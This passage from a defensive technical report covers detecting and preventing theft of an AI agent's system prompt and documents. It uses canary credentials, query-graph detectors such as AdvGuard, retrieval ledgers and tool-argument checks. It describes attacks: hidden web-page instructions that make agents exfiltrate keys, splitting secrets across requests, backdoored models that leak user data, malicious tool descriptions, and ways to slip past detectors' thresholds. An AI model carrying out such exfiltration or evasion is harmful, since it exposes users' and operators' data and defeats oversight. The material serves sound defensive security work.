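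Raz and colleagues tested documents, not system prompts. A document keeps its odd spaces when someone copies the file, but a model that recites a prompt regenerates it token by token and may use ordinary spaces. The decoy method doesn't suit a working prompt because it generates new text to hide the identifier. The system also depends on AI companies running the filter. It would help Larkfield most if a thief pasted a marked file into a service that had agreed to look for the marks.

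### Canaries that raise an alarm

The marks described so far help only once Larkfield, or a cooperating company, sees the stolen text. A canary can raise an alarm even if neither does. It is a unique planted string, credential or address with no legitimate use, so activity involving it suggests somebody has read the text around it. A typical example is a working key to an empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) account that records every attempt to use the key.

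Thieves sometimes try stolen keys very quickly. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six machines that stole 53 canary AWS credentials from a group of decoy servers over six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, the machines tried to use the key to run the cheapest model on Amazon's AI service. The keys were in files that the servers offered over the web, not in prompts, but the thefts show what an automated thief does with a credential.

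From July to November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, tried the same idea on prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that he planted canaries in two million prompts sent to widely used AI services and found three breached providers, stolen prompts, and privacy settings that had no effect. Each prompt contained its own web addresses and credentials, so a single use of any of them could identify the request it came from. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, Dragos could also tell which model, router and privacy setting the request had used.

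An AI service may pass a request on to other companies, so the researchers needed a way to trace its route. They included the URL of an image on a Dragos server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the request. They also sent slightly malformed requests. Each router wrapped its own error message around the one it received, which exposed the chain behind it. They traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system they couldn't identify.

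The largest breach involved a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, each in a single request. The attacker stole every request in those periods. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Moore inferred that the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems, but this has not been confirmed. At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests had used a setting called Zero Data Retention, which is supposed to stop the provider from storing them.

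In some cases the attackers tested the keys within hours. They looked for stored files and passwords and tried to switch on AI models and create their own accounts, making tens of thousands of requests to AWS. None of the three providers knew of the breach until Dragos told them.

Other prompts leaked on an open marketplace for running models, where some sellers offered the lowest price, switched on request logging and read the requests. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* notes that they used standard logging features and didn't have to bypass any control. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to a server with them.

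KBY Technologies also reports that a Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos didn't name, opened the planted links in over half of the test prompts that reached its models from July to October. It opened the links in about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or no retention. One link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of the prompt.

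OpenRouter, the routing service that Zheng and colleagues used for JustAsk, responded within days. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the company removed three providers and withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is a provider's access point for one model), some of them only as a precaution. The company said the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it was adapting the canary method for its own tests. It hadn't named the three providers by 1 December, according to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

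ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita, which OpenRouter has not confirmed. Whether or not that is right, the explanations it attributes to the companies show how differently prompts can escape:

- At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
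- At Phala, an attacker compromised a server that was processing requests on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November.
- Novita had set up its routing wrongly, so some requests for MiniMax models went to MiniMax's own service between 28 May and 11 November.

The experiment doesn't show how common such leaks are. Techno-Science notes that it used secrets created for the purpose and isn't evidence that every AI provider discloses its customers' text. Some alarms are also stronger evidence than others. An automated system may open a link in a prompt without anyone reading the prompt, whereas someone who tries a password is clearly doing so deliberately.

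Larkfield can use the method on a small scale by putting a different canary in the prompt for each provider and each version. If someone uses the key from version 14, the registry shows which copy it came from and the earliest date it could have been stolen, and the company can begin its response to the leak. It should keep old canaries active long after it retires a version, because one of Dragos's links surfaced after 24 days and others, according to Cybernews, only after months. It also has to make sure the agent never uses the key, because that would set off a false alarm. The lack of an alert is weak evidence that the prompt hasn't leaked, because a competitor who wants the refund rules has no reason to try an AWS key.

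The calculations about rotation also don't hold if the prompt leaks at a provider. Larkfield sends all 1,000 tokens to its provider every time the model runs, so someone copying that traffic gets the whole prompt from one request, without asking the agent anything. They get version 15 with the first customer message after its release. Larkfield then has to change its provider, or the route its requests take, before a new prompt will help.

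## Detecting extraction in sequences of queries and retrievals

Version records and canaries mostly help Larkfield after its prompt has leaked. The company might stop an extraction in progress by monitoring the queries that customers send and the passages that the agent fetches from the document store.

Imagine that one customer sends these five messages. The last two columns contain invented similarity scores, which the next part uses.

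| Query | What the customer asks for | Most similar earlier query | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the agent decides who gets a refund | None | None |
| 2 | The guidelines it follows on refunds | 1 | 0.70 |
| 3 | The exact wording of those guidelines | 2 | 0.80 |
| 4 | The guidelines as a table | 2 | 0.75 |
| 5 | The guidelines in French | 2 | 0.85 |

An honest customer with a rejected claim might send any one of these messages, but most would stop once they knew whether they qualified for a refund. This customer keeps asking for the same text in new forms, a pattern that a filter can't detect if it checks each message separately.

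### How AdvGuard links queries together

AdvGuard, the detector built by Nayan and colleagues, checks each query before it reaches the model. It first uses a classifier to judge the query by itself. The researchers trained DeBERTa-v3, a small language model from Microsoft, to give each query a risk score between 0 and 1. AdvGuard blocks any query that scores above 0.8, which should stop blatant requests before there is any history to analyse.

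Queries that pass go into a similarity graph, in which each query is a point. AdvGuard finds the most similar earlier query in the session, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and links the two if the similarity exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers took 10,000 harmless queries, measured how similar each was to its second-nearest neighbour, and chose the value that 80% of these similarities fell below. Linked queries form a group, and the group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links. With a threshold of 0.60, the five messages above form one group with a score of

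0.70 + 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.85 = 3.10.

AdvGuard then applies Grubbs' test, a standard test for outliers, to see whether the highest-scoring group stands out:

*G* = (highest score − mean score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose the same session contains nine pairs of related messages about products and deliveries, with scores from 0.62 to 0.78 and an average of 0.70. The mean of all ten scores is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.76, so *G* is 2.84. This exceeds 2.41, the cut-off for ten groups at AdvGuard's 1% significance level, so the refund group goes forward for closer analysis.

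A high score can have an innocent cause. A customer might ask five questions about a cracked lamp, each resembling the one before, and also reach 3.10. But the lamp questions form a chain, whereas queries 1, 3, 4 and 5 about the refund guidelines all link to query 2 in a star shape.

To capture this difference, AdvGuard builds a line graph. Each link in the original graph becomes a point, and AdvGuard connects two points if their links share a query. The chain becomes a row of four points with three connections. The star becomes four points with six connections, because all four links meet at query 2.

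A graph convolutional network, a neural network designed for graphs, then classifies the result. Each point starts with one number, the similarity of its link. In each of three layers, the network combines a point's value with those of its neighbours, so information can travel up to three connections. The network then averages the points and labels the group hostile or harmless. If the label is hostile, AdvGuard refuses all further queries in the session. Neither shape proves an attack, since a customer who wants ten versions of a gift message also produces a star, so the network has to learn from labelled examples which combinations of shape and similarity usually come from attacks.

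### What the tests found

Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four attack methods with nine times as many harmless ones, including maths problems and sentences from film reviews. AdvGuard's recall ranged from 91.1% to 100%, and its false-positive rate never exceeded 3.4%. It added an average of 33 milliseconds per query.

They compared AdvGuard with two public filters that judge queries one at a time, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's LLM Guard. Against LeakAgent, an attack that trains a model by trial and error to write extraction queries, Prompt Guard caught about 35%, LLM Guard about 71% and AdvGuard at least 94%. Against the paraphrased queries of Zhang and colleagues, both filters caught at least 92%. With two of the five harmless sets, they caught slightly more than AdvGuard but also raised more false alarms. Linking queries seems to help most when the individual queries are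 well disguised.

A harder test used harmless queries from multi-turn conversations, in which follow-up questions tend to resemble one another. AdvGuard caught every attack query and flagged 1.34% to 3.42% of the harmless ones. When the researchers tested each stage separately, they reported a false-positive rate of zero for two of the three sets of conversations, and they don't explain the difference.

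In the stage-by-stage test, the classifier alone had a recall of 69%. Adding the outlier test raised this to 100%, and the graph network then reduced false alarms from 6.7% to 3.2% on one set. Nayan and colleagues' conclusion that graph learning is necessary seems too strong, because the plain sum of similarities had already separated most attacks from harmless traffic.

To test the graph network on unfamiliar attacks, the researchers trained it on three of the four attack families and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each family. Average recall was 99.98%, with no false positives. However, each test set consisted of about 2,000 ready-made graphs, half of them hostile, so this didn't test the whole system on live traffic. All four families also generate many variants of a query. JustAsk switches between 28 types of probe and may leave a different pattern, but the researchers didn't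 test it.

Finally, they placed AdvGuard between four models and two adaptive attacks, PLEAK and LeakAgent. The attacks recovered the exact prompt in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. The table shows LeakAgent's results on two of the models. "Whole prompt" is the share of prompts that appeared in full in the attacker's text, and "wording" is the ROUGE-L score.

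| Defence | Llama 3.2, whole prompt | Llama 3.2, wording | Qwen 2.5, whole prompt | Qwen 2.5, wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 0.95 | 98% | 0.94 |
| Instructions before and after the query | 81% | 0.89 | 95% | 0.91 |
| Output filter | 12% | 0.44 | 33% | 0.66 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 3% | 0.25 | 14% | 0.61 |
| PromptKeeper | 2% | 0.37 | 3% | 0.34 |
| AdvGuard | 1% | 0.17 | 9% | 0.52 |

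AdvGuard did about as well as obfuscation and PromptKeeper, and it needs only the queries, so it is practical for a company that rents its model. But the wording score of 0.52 on Qwen suggests that an attacker may still have learned a good deal about the prompt without getting a complete copy. The paper doesn't report which stage blocked the attacks.

### Attacks that are too short or too slow

AdvGuard applies the outlier test and the graph network only once a group contains 30 related queries, then repeats the check every ten queries. In one example, recall was still 97% with a minimum of 20 queries, but it fell to 62% with a minimum of ten and 45% with a minimum of five. JustAsk needed fewer than five turns on average, even against closed models, so most of its extractions would be over before AdvGuard's first check.

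The single-query classifier has to stop these short attacks, but its test results are mixed. In the test with conversations, it had 69% recall and flagged up to 18.3% of harmless queries. In another test, it had at least 95% recall and at most 1.2% false positives. That test drew its attack queries from published collections, and the classifier may have been trained on some of them, since the paper doesn't identify the classifier's training data. Larkfield should plan for 69% recall. If 31% of attack queries get through and attempts are independent, an attacker needs about three attempts on average to get past the classifier.

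Slow attacks can also avoid the graph. AdvGuard clears its records at a fixed interval, such as 24 hours. Under Larkfield's limit of 20 queries per account per day, a group could never reach the minimum of 30 queries before the reset. An attacker could send the 90 queries calculated earlier over five days without the graph network examining any of them. Larkfield would need to lower the minimum or keep the graph longer.

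The outlier test can miss an attacker who produces more than one suspicious group. Suppose the attacker in the example also asks repeatedly about the agent's tools, so that a second group with a score of 3.10 replaces one of the ordinary pairs. The standard deviation rises to 1.01 and *G* falls to 1.90, below the cut-off, although the session now contains twice as much suspicious activity. Statisticians call this masking, and tests designed for several outliers reduce it. If a session has only one group, the test has nothing to compare it with, and the paper doesn't explain what AdvGuard does in that case.

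Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who use several accounts. They argue that spreading an attack over several identities would increase the number of queries it needs, but an attacker who can pool the replies may not need more. They also exclude attacks that arrive through retrieved documents or tools, such as ExtraHerO's probes, which are on a malicious web page and not typed into the chat by a user.

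The test conditions also differed from Larkfield's service. The four target models were small open models, including GPT-2 from 2019. Each stream of conversations contained thousands of queries, but the original conversations averaged about four to 12 turns, so a stream must have combined hundreds of them. This looks more like the traffic of a whole service than one customer's session, in which the outlier test would have far fewer groups to compare.

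### Why most alarms are false

When attacks are rare, even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose Larkfield's agent receives a million queries, of which 100 are hostile. A detector with full recall and a false-positive rate of 1.34%, AdvGuard's lowest in the main conversation test, catches all 100 but also flags

999,900 × 0.0134 ≈ 13,400

harmless queries. The share of alarms that are real is

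100 ÷ (100 + 13,400) = 0.74%.

In a test stream where one in ten queries is an attack, 89% of the same detector's alarms would be real. The detector works just as well in Larkfield's service, but far more harmless queries there can trigger false alarms.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. A test with 8,000 harmless queries can't establish a rate that low. Even if it produced no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.04%, or nearly 400 false alarms per million queries.

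Reviewing the 13,500 alarms at two minutes each would take an employee 450 hours. AdvGuard's automatic response avoids this work but ends the session, which is harsh on someone who was only asking about a lamp. When the signal is weak, the response should be mild, such as requesting an order number or generating the reply from a prompt that contains only public policy.

Larkfield could also run a second check on the flagged queries. If this check caught 90% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless queries, independently of the first, there would be 90 real alarms and 134 false ones, so 40% of the alarms would be real. In practice, two detectors often misjudge the same queries, so the improvement would be smaller.

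*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a staged system of this kind for cyber misuse. It scores each request using little compute, compares it with related traffic from earlier conversations, and uses a language model to check the few suspicious cases for a coordinated attack. The system still helped with 100 times as much background traffic, but it worked much better with ten times as much. In Larkfield's example, harmless queries outnumber hostile ones by about 10,000 to one.

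### What retrievals reveal

Larkfield can only guess why a customer sent a query, but it knows exactly which passages its software returned. Suppose the document store holds 400 passages, each search returns three, and two people have each made ten searches. The figures in the table are invented.

| Signal | Customer with a cracked lamp | Someone copying the store |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct passages fetched | 8 | 27 |
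| Share of returned passages that were new to this person | 27% | 90% |
| Spread of topics | 0.8 bits | 3 bits |
| Instruction or memory files returned | None | Possibly one |
| Planted documents returned | None | Likely in time |

The share of new passages measures how quickly someone's coverage of the store is growing. A customer with one problem keeps getting the same articles, while a person copying the store wants new ones. To measure the spread of topics, Larkfield can use entropy again:

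spread = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of returned passages on topic *i*. If three-quarters are about lamps and a quarter about refunds, the spread is 0.8 bits. If they fall evenly into eight topics, it is 3 bits. A high figure isn't proof of copying, because someone furnishing an office may want to read about desks, lamps, delivery and bulk discounts on the same afternoon.

Measures of volume would miss a customer who finds the draft prompt among the staff notes with a single search. The software should therefore raise an alarm if such a file appears even once in a customer's results. An agent that loads its own memory file at the start of each session needs a narrower rule. For example, the software could raise an alarm when one customer's session retrieves a memory written during another customer's session.

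The planted documents are canaries, such as an article about a product that doesn't exist. A search for lamps could return a canary by accident, so Larkfield should first check each canary against past queries. If this happened once in 100,000 searches, a million searches would produce ten false alarms, far fewer than the 13,400 from the query detector.

*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) proposes adding canary strings to the passages an agent retrieves and treating any that appear in its output as a sign of extraction. Paraphrasing easily removes these strings, as it does the marks in copies of a prompt.

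### How well defences protect documents

Most experiments in this area test the extraction of documents, not system prompts. Larkfield can use them to judge how easily someone could copy its help articles and staff notes, but they apply to the prompt only if the store contains a copy or summary of it.

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compares six attacks on systems that search a document store before answering. It tests four defences on four collections: medical questions, company emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon facts. Five of the attacks tell the model to copy whatever the search returned. The sixth, IKEA, asks ordinary-looking questions and uses the answers to decide which topics to pursue.

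A language model that screened each query for hostile intent blocked most of the five explicit attacks but was ineffective against IKEA. Another defence discarded passages with low similarity to the query. This worked against attacks that use strings of optimised tokens, whose matches typically scored around 0.2, compared with around 0.4 for IKEA's. Raising the minimum to 0.5 or more stopped nearly every attack but also discarded many passages that honest users needed.

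The other two defences were instructions to the model, one to withhold sensitive material and the other to summarise the passages instead of repeating them. In one test on Vietnamese medical text, summarising reduced a measure of copied wording from 100 to about 4. IKEA scored only 2 on this measure without any defence, because it obtains information mostly in paraphrase. Qi and colleagues conclude that no single defence is enough. They didn't test any detector that analyses multiple queries together.

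One of their experiments suggests that AdvGuard's approach may be unsuitable for protecting documents. They made each attack avoid queries that resembled its earlier ones, and all six attacks then found more distinct material for each passage retrieved. IKEA's figure rose from 24.5% to 35.5%. Someone rebuilding a prompt returns to the same text, but someone copying a document store does better by asking something different each time. The copier's queries would form few links in AdvGuard's graph, so Larkfield needs to count the passages as well. IKEA's original 24.5% is also close to the 27% for the customer with the cracked lamp, so the share of new passages may not expose a careful attacker, though the total number of distinct passages would still grow.

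*Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that, like Larkfield's, choose a tool and write the search themselves. Its attack, ToolSiphon, takes names, identifiers and other details from each answer and builds the next question around them, which leads the agent to related records it hasn't returned yet. With a limit of 200 queries against stores of 200 records, ToolSiphon recovered an average of 74.3% of the records when it had descriptions of the agent's other tools, and 66.3% when it didn't.

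Defences reduced these figures but did not stop the attack. On a medical store, a keyword filter lowered recovery from 82% to 77%, and an instruction in the system prompt to refuse extraction requests lowered it to 58%. The same instruction lowered recovery from 59% to 42% and from 74% to 63% on two other stores. A language model that judged the intent of each query and a filter on copied wording also helped.

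*SNAPRAG* (2026) reports a similar result with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. The classifier blocked between 1.2% and 40.8% of attack queries, depending on the agent. Even on the agent where it blocked the largest share, the attack recovered 50.7% of the documents. The share of queries blocked is therefore a poor measure of how well a defence protects the documents.

Zang and colleagues' comparison of ToolSiphon with ordinary use gives the most useful result for detection. The table shows how much of the medical store someone could have reconstructed from the replies.

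| Source of questions | 200 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions written by a model | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Public health questions | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| Expert medical questions | 41% | 45% | 53% |
| ToolSiphon | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |

An alarm at 60% would have separated ToolSiphon from all the ordinary use in this table, but by then the attacker would have most of the records. An alarm at 30% would come sooner but would also flag the person asking expert questions. Larkfield's customers have narrower interests than a medical examiner, so it could probably set a lower limit without flagging many of them. It would have to base that limit on its own traffic, especially as ToolSiphon's coverage fell when the store grew to 1,000 records.

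ToolSiphon couldn't recover records that the attacker's account wasn't permitted to see, but many tools have no such control. Zang and colleagues surveyed 4,626 tools in three collections and found that 56.2% lacked tool-level permissions.

### Why limits should follow the account

Suppose Larkfield lets each session fetch up to 32 distinct passages. An attacker who fetches 20 new ones in each of 20 sessions gets

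20 × 20 = 400

passages, which is the entire store, and never comes close to the limit. Tightening the limit to 15 would only make the attacker use 27 sessions.

An account ledger solves this by recording the distinct passages that an account has fetched across all its sessions. With a limit of 80 passages in any 30 days, the same attacker would reach the limit after four sessions, having fetched a fifth of the store. The ledger needs only one bit per passage to show whether an account has seen it, so 400 passages take 50 bytes, or a little more if Larkfield also records the dates. A similar record of related queries would let AdvGuard's groups grow from one day to the next, so an account sending 20 queries a day could reach the minimum of 30 on its second day.

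The attacker can respond by opening ten accounts and fetching 40 passages from each. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges this weakness in its own per-user defence and suggests that stronger identity or payment checks would make disposable accounts harder to obtain. With the order-number check suggested earlier, Larkfield could keep a joint ledger for accounts that share a card or address. The ten accounts would then jointly reach the limit of 80 passages after fetching eight each.

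If the accounts don't share a card or address, Larkfield could look for accounts that seem to have divided the store between them. Two accounts that each fetched 40 of the 400 passages at random would have four in common on average, and ordinary customers would probably share more because many read the same popular articles. Ten busy accounts, no two of which shared a passage, would therefore be odd. But 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so even if only one innocent pair in a million looked suspicious, there would be about 50 false matches.

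### The cost to privacy

To catch slower attackers, Larkfield has to keep records about all its customers for longer. The text of their queries is the most sensitive, because people tell a shop's agent their address, their complaint and sometimes the illness that delayed a return. Embeddings are harder to read, but someone who obtained them could often reconstruct much of a short message. A list of passage numbers reveals less. For a furniture shop, the list will usually contain little sensitive information, though articles about cots or bath rails can hint at a pregnancy or a disability. If an agent answers medical questions, even the list of passages is sensitive.

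Larkfield might therefore keep embeddings for a few days, passage numbers for 30 days, and the text of queries only for sessions under investigation. Keeping passage numbers for 30 days would slow an attacker considerably, since an account that stayed within 80 new passages a month would need five months to copy the store. But a few days of embeddings could be too little to reveal an attacker who sent only two or three related queries a day. Privacy law may also restrict what the company can keep and how long, and the records would themselves be worth stealing.

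Linking accounts by address can also group people who have nothing else in common. Six students furnishing a rented house could together read more than 80 articles in a month. If Larkfield's software blocked them all, they would need a way to reach a member of staff who could check their orders and restore access.

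## Checking tool arguments for leaked prompt text

Larkfield can limit what people ask its agent and which passages the agent fetches, but neither limit covers what the agent sends out through its tools.

Suppose a customer reports a cracked lamp and asks the agent to email the details to a second address. The agent writes two paragraphs about the lamp and a third containing the refund rules, then tells the customer that the email is on its way. A filter that checks only replies would miss the leak because the refund rules appear only in the email. The table shows similar ways the prompt could leak, assuming Larkfield has also given the agent tools for opening web pages, searching the web and saving files.

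| Tool argument | How prompt text could leave | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Email body | As an extra paragraph | The recipient |
| Web address | As text added to the end of the address | The website's owner |
| Search query | As a sentence among the search terms | The search provider |
| File name | As a rule written into the name | Anyone who can see the folder |

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can carry data because websites commonly log the full addresses that visitors request. According to the security company PromptArmor, chat apps such as Slack fetch links to show a preview, which sends the same request as a click even if nobody clicks. Larkfield should therefore check links in replies as if they were tool arguments. It can also switch off previews in apps that allow it, including Slack, as Willison (2024)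 relayed.

### How often the reply looks harmless

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured this kind of leak on a test agent that automatically loads a preview of any web page the user mentions. The agent ran on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The user asked only for a summary, but the researchers had put an API key in the agent's context and hidden an instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text telling the agent to send the key elsewhere.

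In 423 of 480 runs, or 88%, the agent sent data to the attacker's server (about 89% in the paper's abstract). In 95% of these cases its final reply was harmless, so checking only the replies would have missed the leak. The agent sent nothing in 120 runs with ordinary pages.

Half of the attacks told the agent to split the key into four pieces and send each in a separate request. The first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 26.3% of these runs, compared with 96.7% of the others. Some of this difference came from failed attacks, because the agent sent something in only 77% of the split runs, compared with 99% of the others. The paper also reports a lower figure for the first three requests (15.8%) than for the first alone, which is impossible under its own definition. The size of the effect is therefore doubtful, but four characters of a key are harder to recognise than the whole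 key.

The researchers then tried several defences against unsplit attacks, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Markers around web content | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Markers and stricter prompt | 57% | 57% |
| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
| Blocking of suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
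| Keyword filter | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

The list of permitted domains gives the clearest result, since the agent tried to send the key every time and the software blocked every attempt. The test of the rule against suspicious addresses was easier, because the rule looked for words such as "collect" and the test server's address contained that word.

The results for the two content filters are hard to interpret. These filters inspect a request after the model has written it, so they don't explain why the model made fewer requests. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when someone is monitoring for them, but they don't say how it would know. The filter for random-looking text never had anything to block. Its threshold was 4.0 bits per character, which is higher than the 3.85 scored by the example key printed in the paper.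 The method would be even less suitable for prompt text, because a stolen paragraph of English looks no more random than any other.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment favoured the attacker, because the key was in plain view, the system prompt was minimal and the format for tool calls was explicit. They tested only one small model, but argue that larger ones could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested a larger model, GPT-4o, with a planted token. The model resisted ten plainly worded attacks in every trial, but when the web page presented the token as a routine technical field, it leaked the token in up to 100% of trials, depending on the wording. Removing the instruction to keep the token secret raised the average leak rate for these disguised attacks only from 32% to 38%, which is within the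 variation between runs. The ChatGPT product, however, resisted in all 48 valid trials, and Rahman and Kim couldn't determine why.

### Which studies targeted the system prompt

Both of these experiments used a planted secret instead of a system prompt, and the attacker only had to control a web page. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes a more demanding attack, Back-Reveal, in which the attacker fine-tunes an open model and persuades people to download it. When a user mentions certain subjects, the model reads the user's details from session memory, encodes them and adds them to a web address. The request goes to the attacker's server, which is disguised as a search service.

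The hidden behaviour appeared in more than 94% of test queries that mentioned those subjects, and the altered models lost less than 1% on a test of ordinary conversation. Zhang and Pei also estimate, by calculation, that five turns could expose about 7.8 of ten personal details if the user cooperates fully. Larkfield rents its model from a known provider, so it would face this attack only if it switched to a model from an untrustworthy source.

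Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who publishes a malicious tool and waits for someone to install it. In *ContextLeak*, they trained a model to write tool names and descriptions that make an agent choose the tool and pass it private context as arguments. Agents chose the malicious tool in 92% of cases when the target was the user's request, 89% when it was the conversation history and 86% when it was the list of installed tools. Claude Code chose it in 22 of 100 trials. Four scanners that read tool descriptions missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious ones. Larkfield would do better to approve each tool by hand, and check it again whenever its description changes, than to rely on such scanners.

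An agent can also send too much without any attacker. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, call this data over-exposure. A customer might ask an agent to email a payment date to an auditor, and the agent might attach the card number too. They define the problem as

over-exposed data = data sent − (data the user meant to send ∪ data the task needs),

counting only data that the agent had retrieved from a tool.

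AgentRaft maps the routes by which data can pass from a tool that reads it to a tool that sends it. It then writes requests that should make the agent follow each route and records what the agent sends. The researchers built four agents from publicly available tools and found over-exposure on 347 of 608 routes, or 57%. They tried five requests per route, and 38% of individual requests led to over-exposure. Larkfield could test its agent this way before release, counting lines from the system prompt as data that no email should contain.

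The most direct evidence on system prompts comes from HiddenLayer, an AI security company. Its *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters* reports that an attacker can get an agent to reveal private context, including its full system prompt, by choosing suitable names for a tool's parameters. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools.) The replies varied, so an attacker would have to check them. McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025), in *Beyond MCP*, extracted system prompts this way from models accessed through APIs and from everyday products. They tested five models, as well as the Claude and ChatGPT desktop apps and the Cursor code editor. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes a similar experiment that used a tool's description, though it was uncertain how accurate the returned text was.

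ExtraHerO also extracted system prompts through a tool, by having agents type them into a web form. In *Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-Based Agentic System*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) treated stealing the prompt as the first step towards taking over a coding agent's tools.

| Study | What the attacker must control | What left the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | A web page the agent loads | A planted API key |
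| Rahman and Kim | A web page the agent loads | A planted token |
| Zhang and Pei | The model and a server | User details from session memory |
| Jia and colleagues | A tool the user installs | The user's request, chat history or tool list |
| Lin and colleagues | Nothing | User data the task didn't need |
| McCauley and colleagues | A tool the agent can use | System prompts and other private context |

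Larkfield can't assume that the leak rates for planted keys apply to its own prompt. A 1,000-token prompt is harder to send unnoticed than a short key. But an attacker can use a paraphrase of the refund rules, whereas a key only works if it is copied exactly.

### The checkpoint between model and tool

Larkfield already has a good place to check for leaks, because the model only proposes a tool call and nothing leaves until the company's software runs it. The software can take five steps before running the call.

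1. Decode and normalise the argument. The software reverses common encodings, removes invisible characters and joins text that the agent has spread over several fields, such as the subject and body of an email.
2. Compare the result with the protected text. An exact search finds copied passages, and a search for words in the same order finds copies with small changes. A language model with a list of the confidential rules can look for paraphrases.
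3. Check the destination. The address on the customer's order carries less risk than one that appeared for the first time in the chat.
4. Add any match to a running ledger for the account.
5. Allow the call, redact part of it, ask someone, or block it.

If the third paragraph of the cracked-lamp email were encoded, the first step would decode it into readable refund rules and the second would match them to the prompt. The software could then delete the paragraph and send the rest. Deleting only the matching words would let a customer test guesses about the refund limit, as chat refusals can. Blocking the call would also allow this, a problem that *Causality Laundering* (2026) calls denial-feedback leakage. Larkfield can avoid much of this leakage by having the agent write a new email from public policy, as it can with blocked replies.

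OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check of this kind, Safe Url, which the company uses in its own products. Safe Url looks for information from a conversation that the agent is about to send to a third party. If it finds any, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and prompts the agent to try another way. It covers page visits in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research.

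Asking the user for approval makes sense when the user is the likely victim. At Larkfield, the person in the chat may be the attacker and would approve, so the company should ask an employee instead.

The check also has to be fast. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes a similar check on data that tools return, and notes that adding seconds to every call would make an interactive agent unusable. Larkfield could run the text searches on every call and use the language model only for longer messages to outside recipients.

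### Adding up small leaks

A rule that looks at one call at a time has the same weakness as a filter on single replies. Suppose the software stops any argument containing at least 50 tokens from the prompt. An agent that sends 40 tokens per call never triggers the rule, and after 25 calls it has sent

25 × 40 = 1,000

tokens, which is the whole prompt.

A ledger records how much of the prompt has already gone out. Each call leaks 40 tokens, so the total is 80 after two calls, and a third would bring it to 120. If Larkfield sets the limit at 10% of the prompt, or 100 tokens, the software checks the total before sending and blocks the third call, so the attacker gets only 80 tokens.

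The ledger should record which prompt tokens the agent has sent, not just how many. Otherwise, an agent that ended every email with the same eight-token phrase from the prompt would exceed the limit on its 13th email, even though it had revealed only eight distinct tokens. Marking each of the 1,000 tokens as sent or unsent takes 125 bytes per account. When Larkfield releases a new prompt version, it should carry over the marks for any text that hasn't changed.

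Ordinary emails will also contain short phrases from the prompt by coincidence. Larkfield could ignore matches of fewer than eight tokens, but an attacker could then extract the prompt in 143 calls, seven tokens at a time. A limit of, say, five emails per order would prevent that without affecting most customers.

An attacker with 13 accounts could take 80 tokens through each to get the full prompt. Larkfield should therefore also keep a ledger for each destination, and combine the ledgers of accounts that share a payment card or delivery address, as it can for retrievals. Lan and colleagues likewise recommend comparing requests to find secrets that an agent has split across them.

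Paraphrased leaks need to be tracked separately. Larkfield could list its confidential rules and have a language model record which ones each account's emails have revealed. It might stop a tool call over one disclosed fraud criterion but ignore a hint about how the agent chooses its tone.

### Limiting where data can go

An allowlist names the destinations a tool may use, and the software refuses all others. It works however the agent words or encodes the prompt text. Rahman and Kim's allowlist stopped every attack, but their setup guaranteed this because the attacker didn't control the only permitted destination. An allowlist also blocks legitimate requests to sites that aren't on it.

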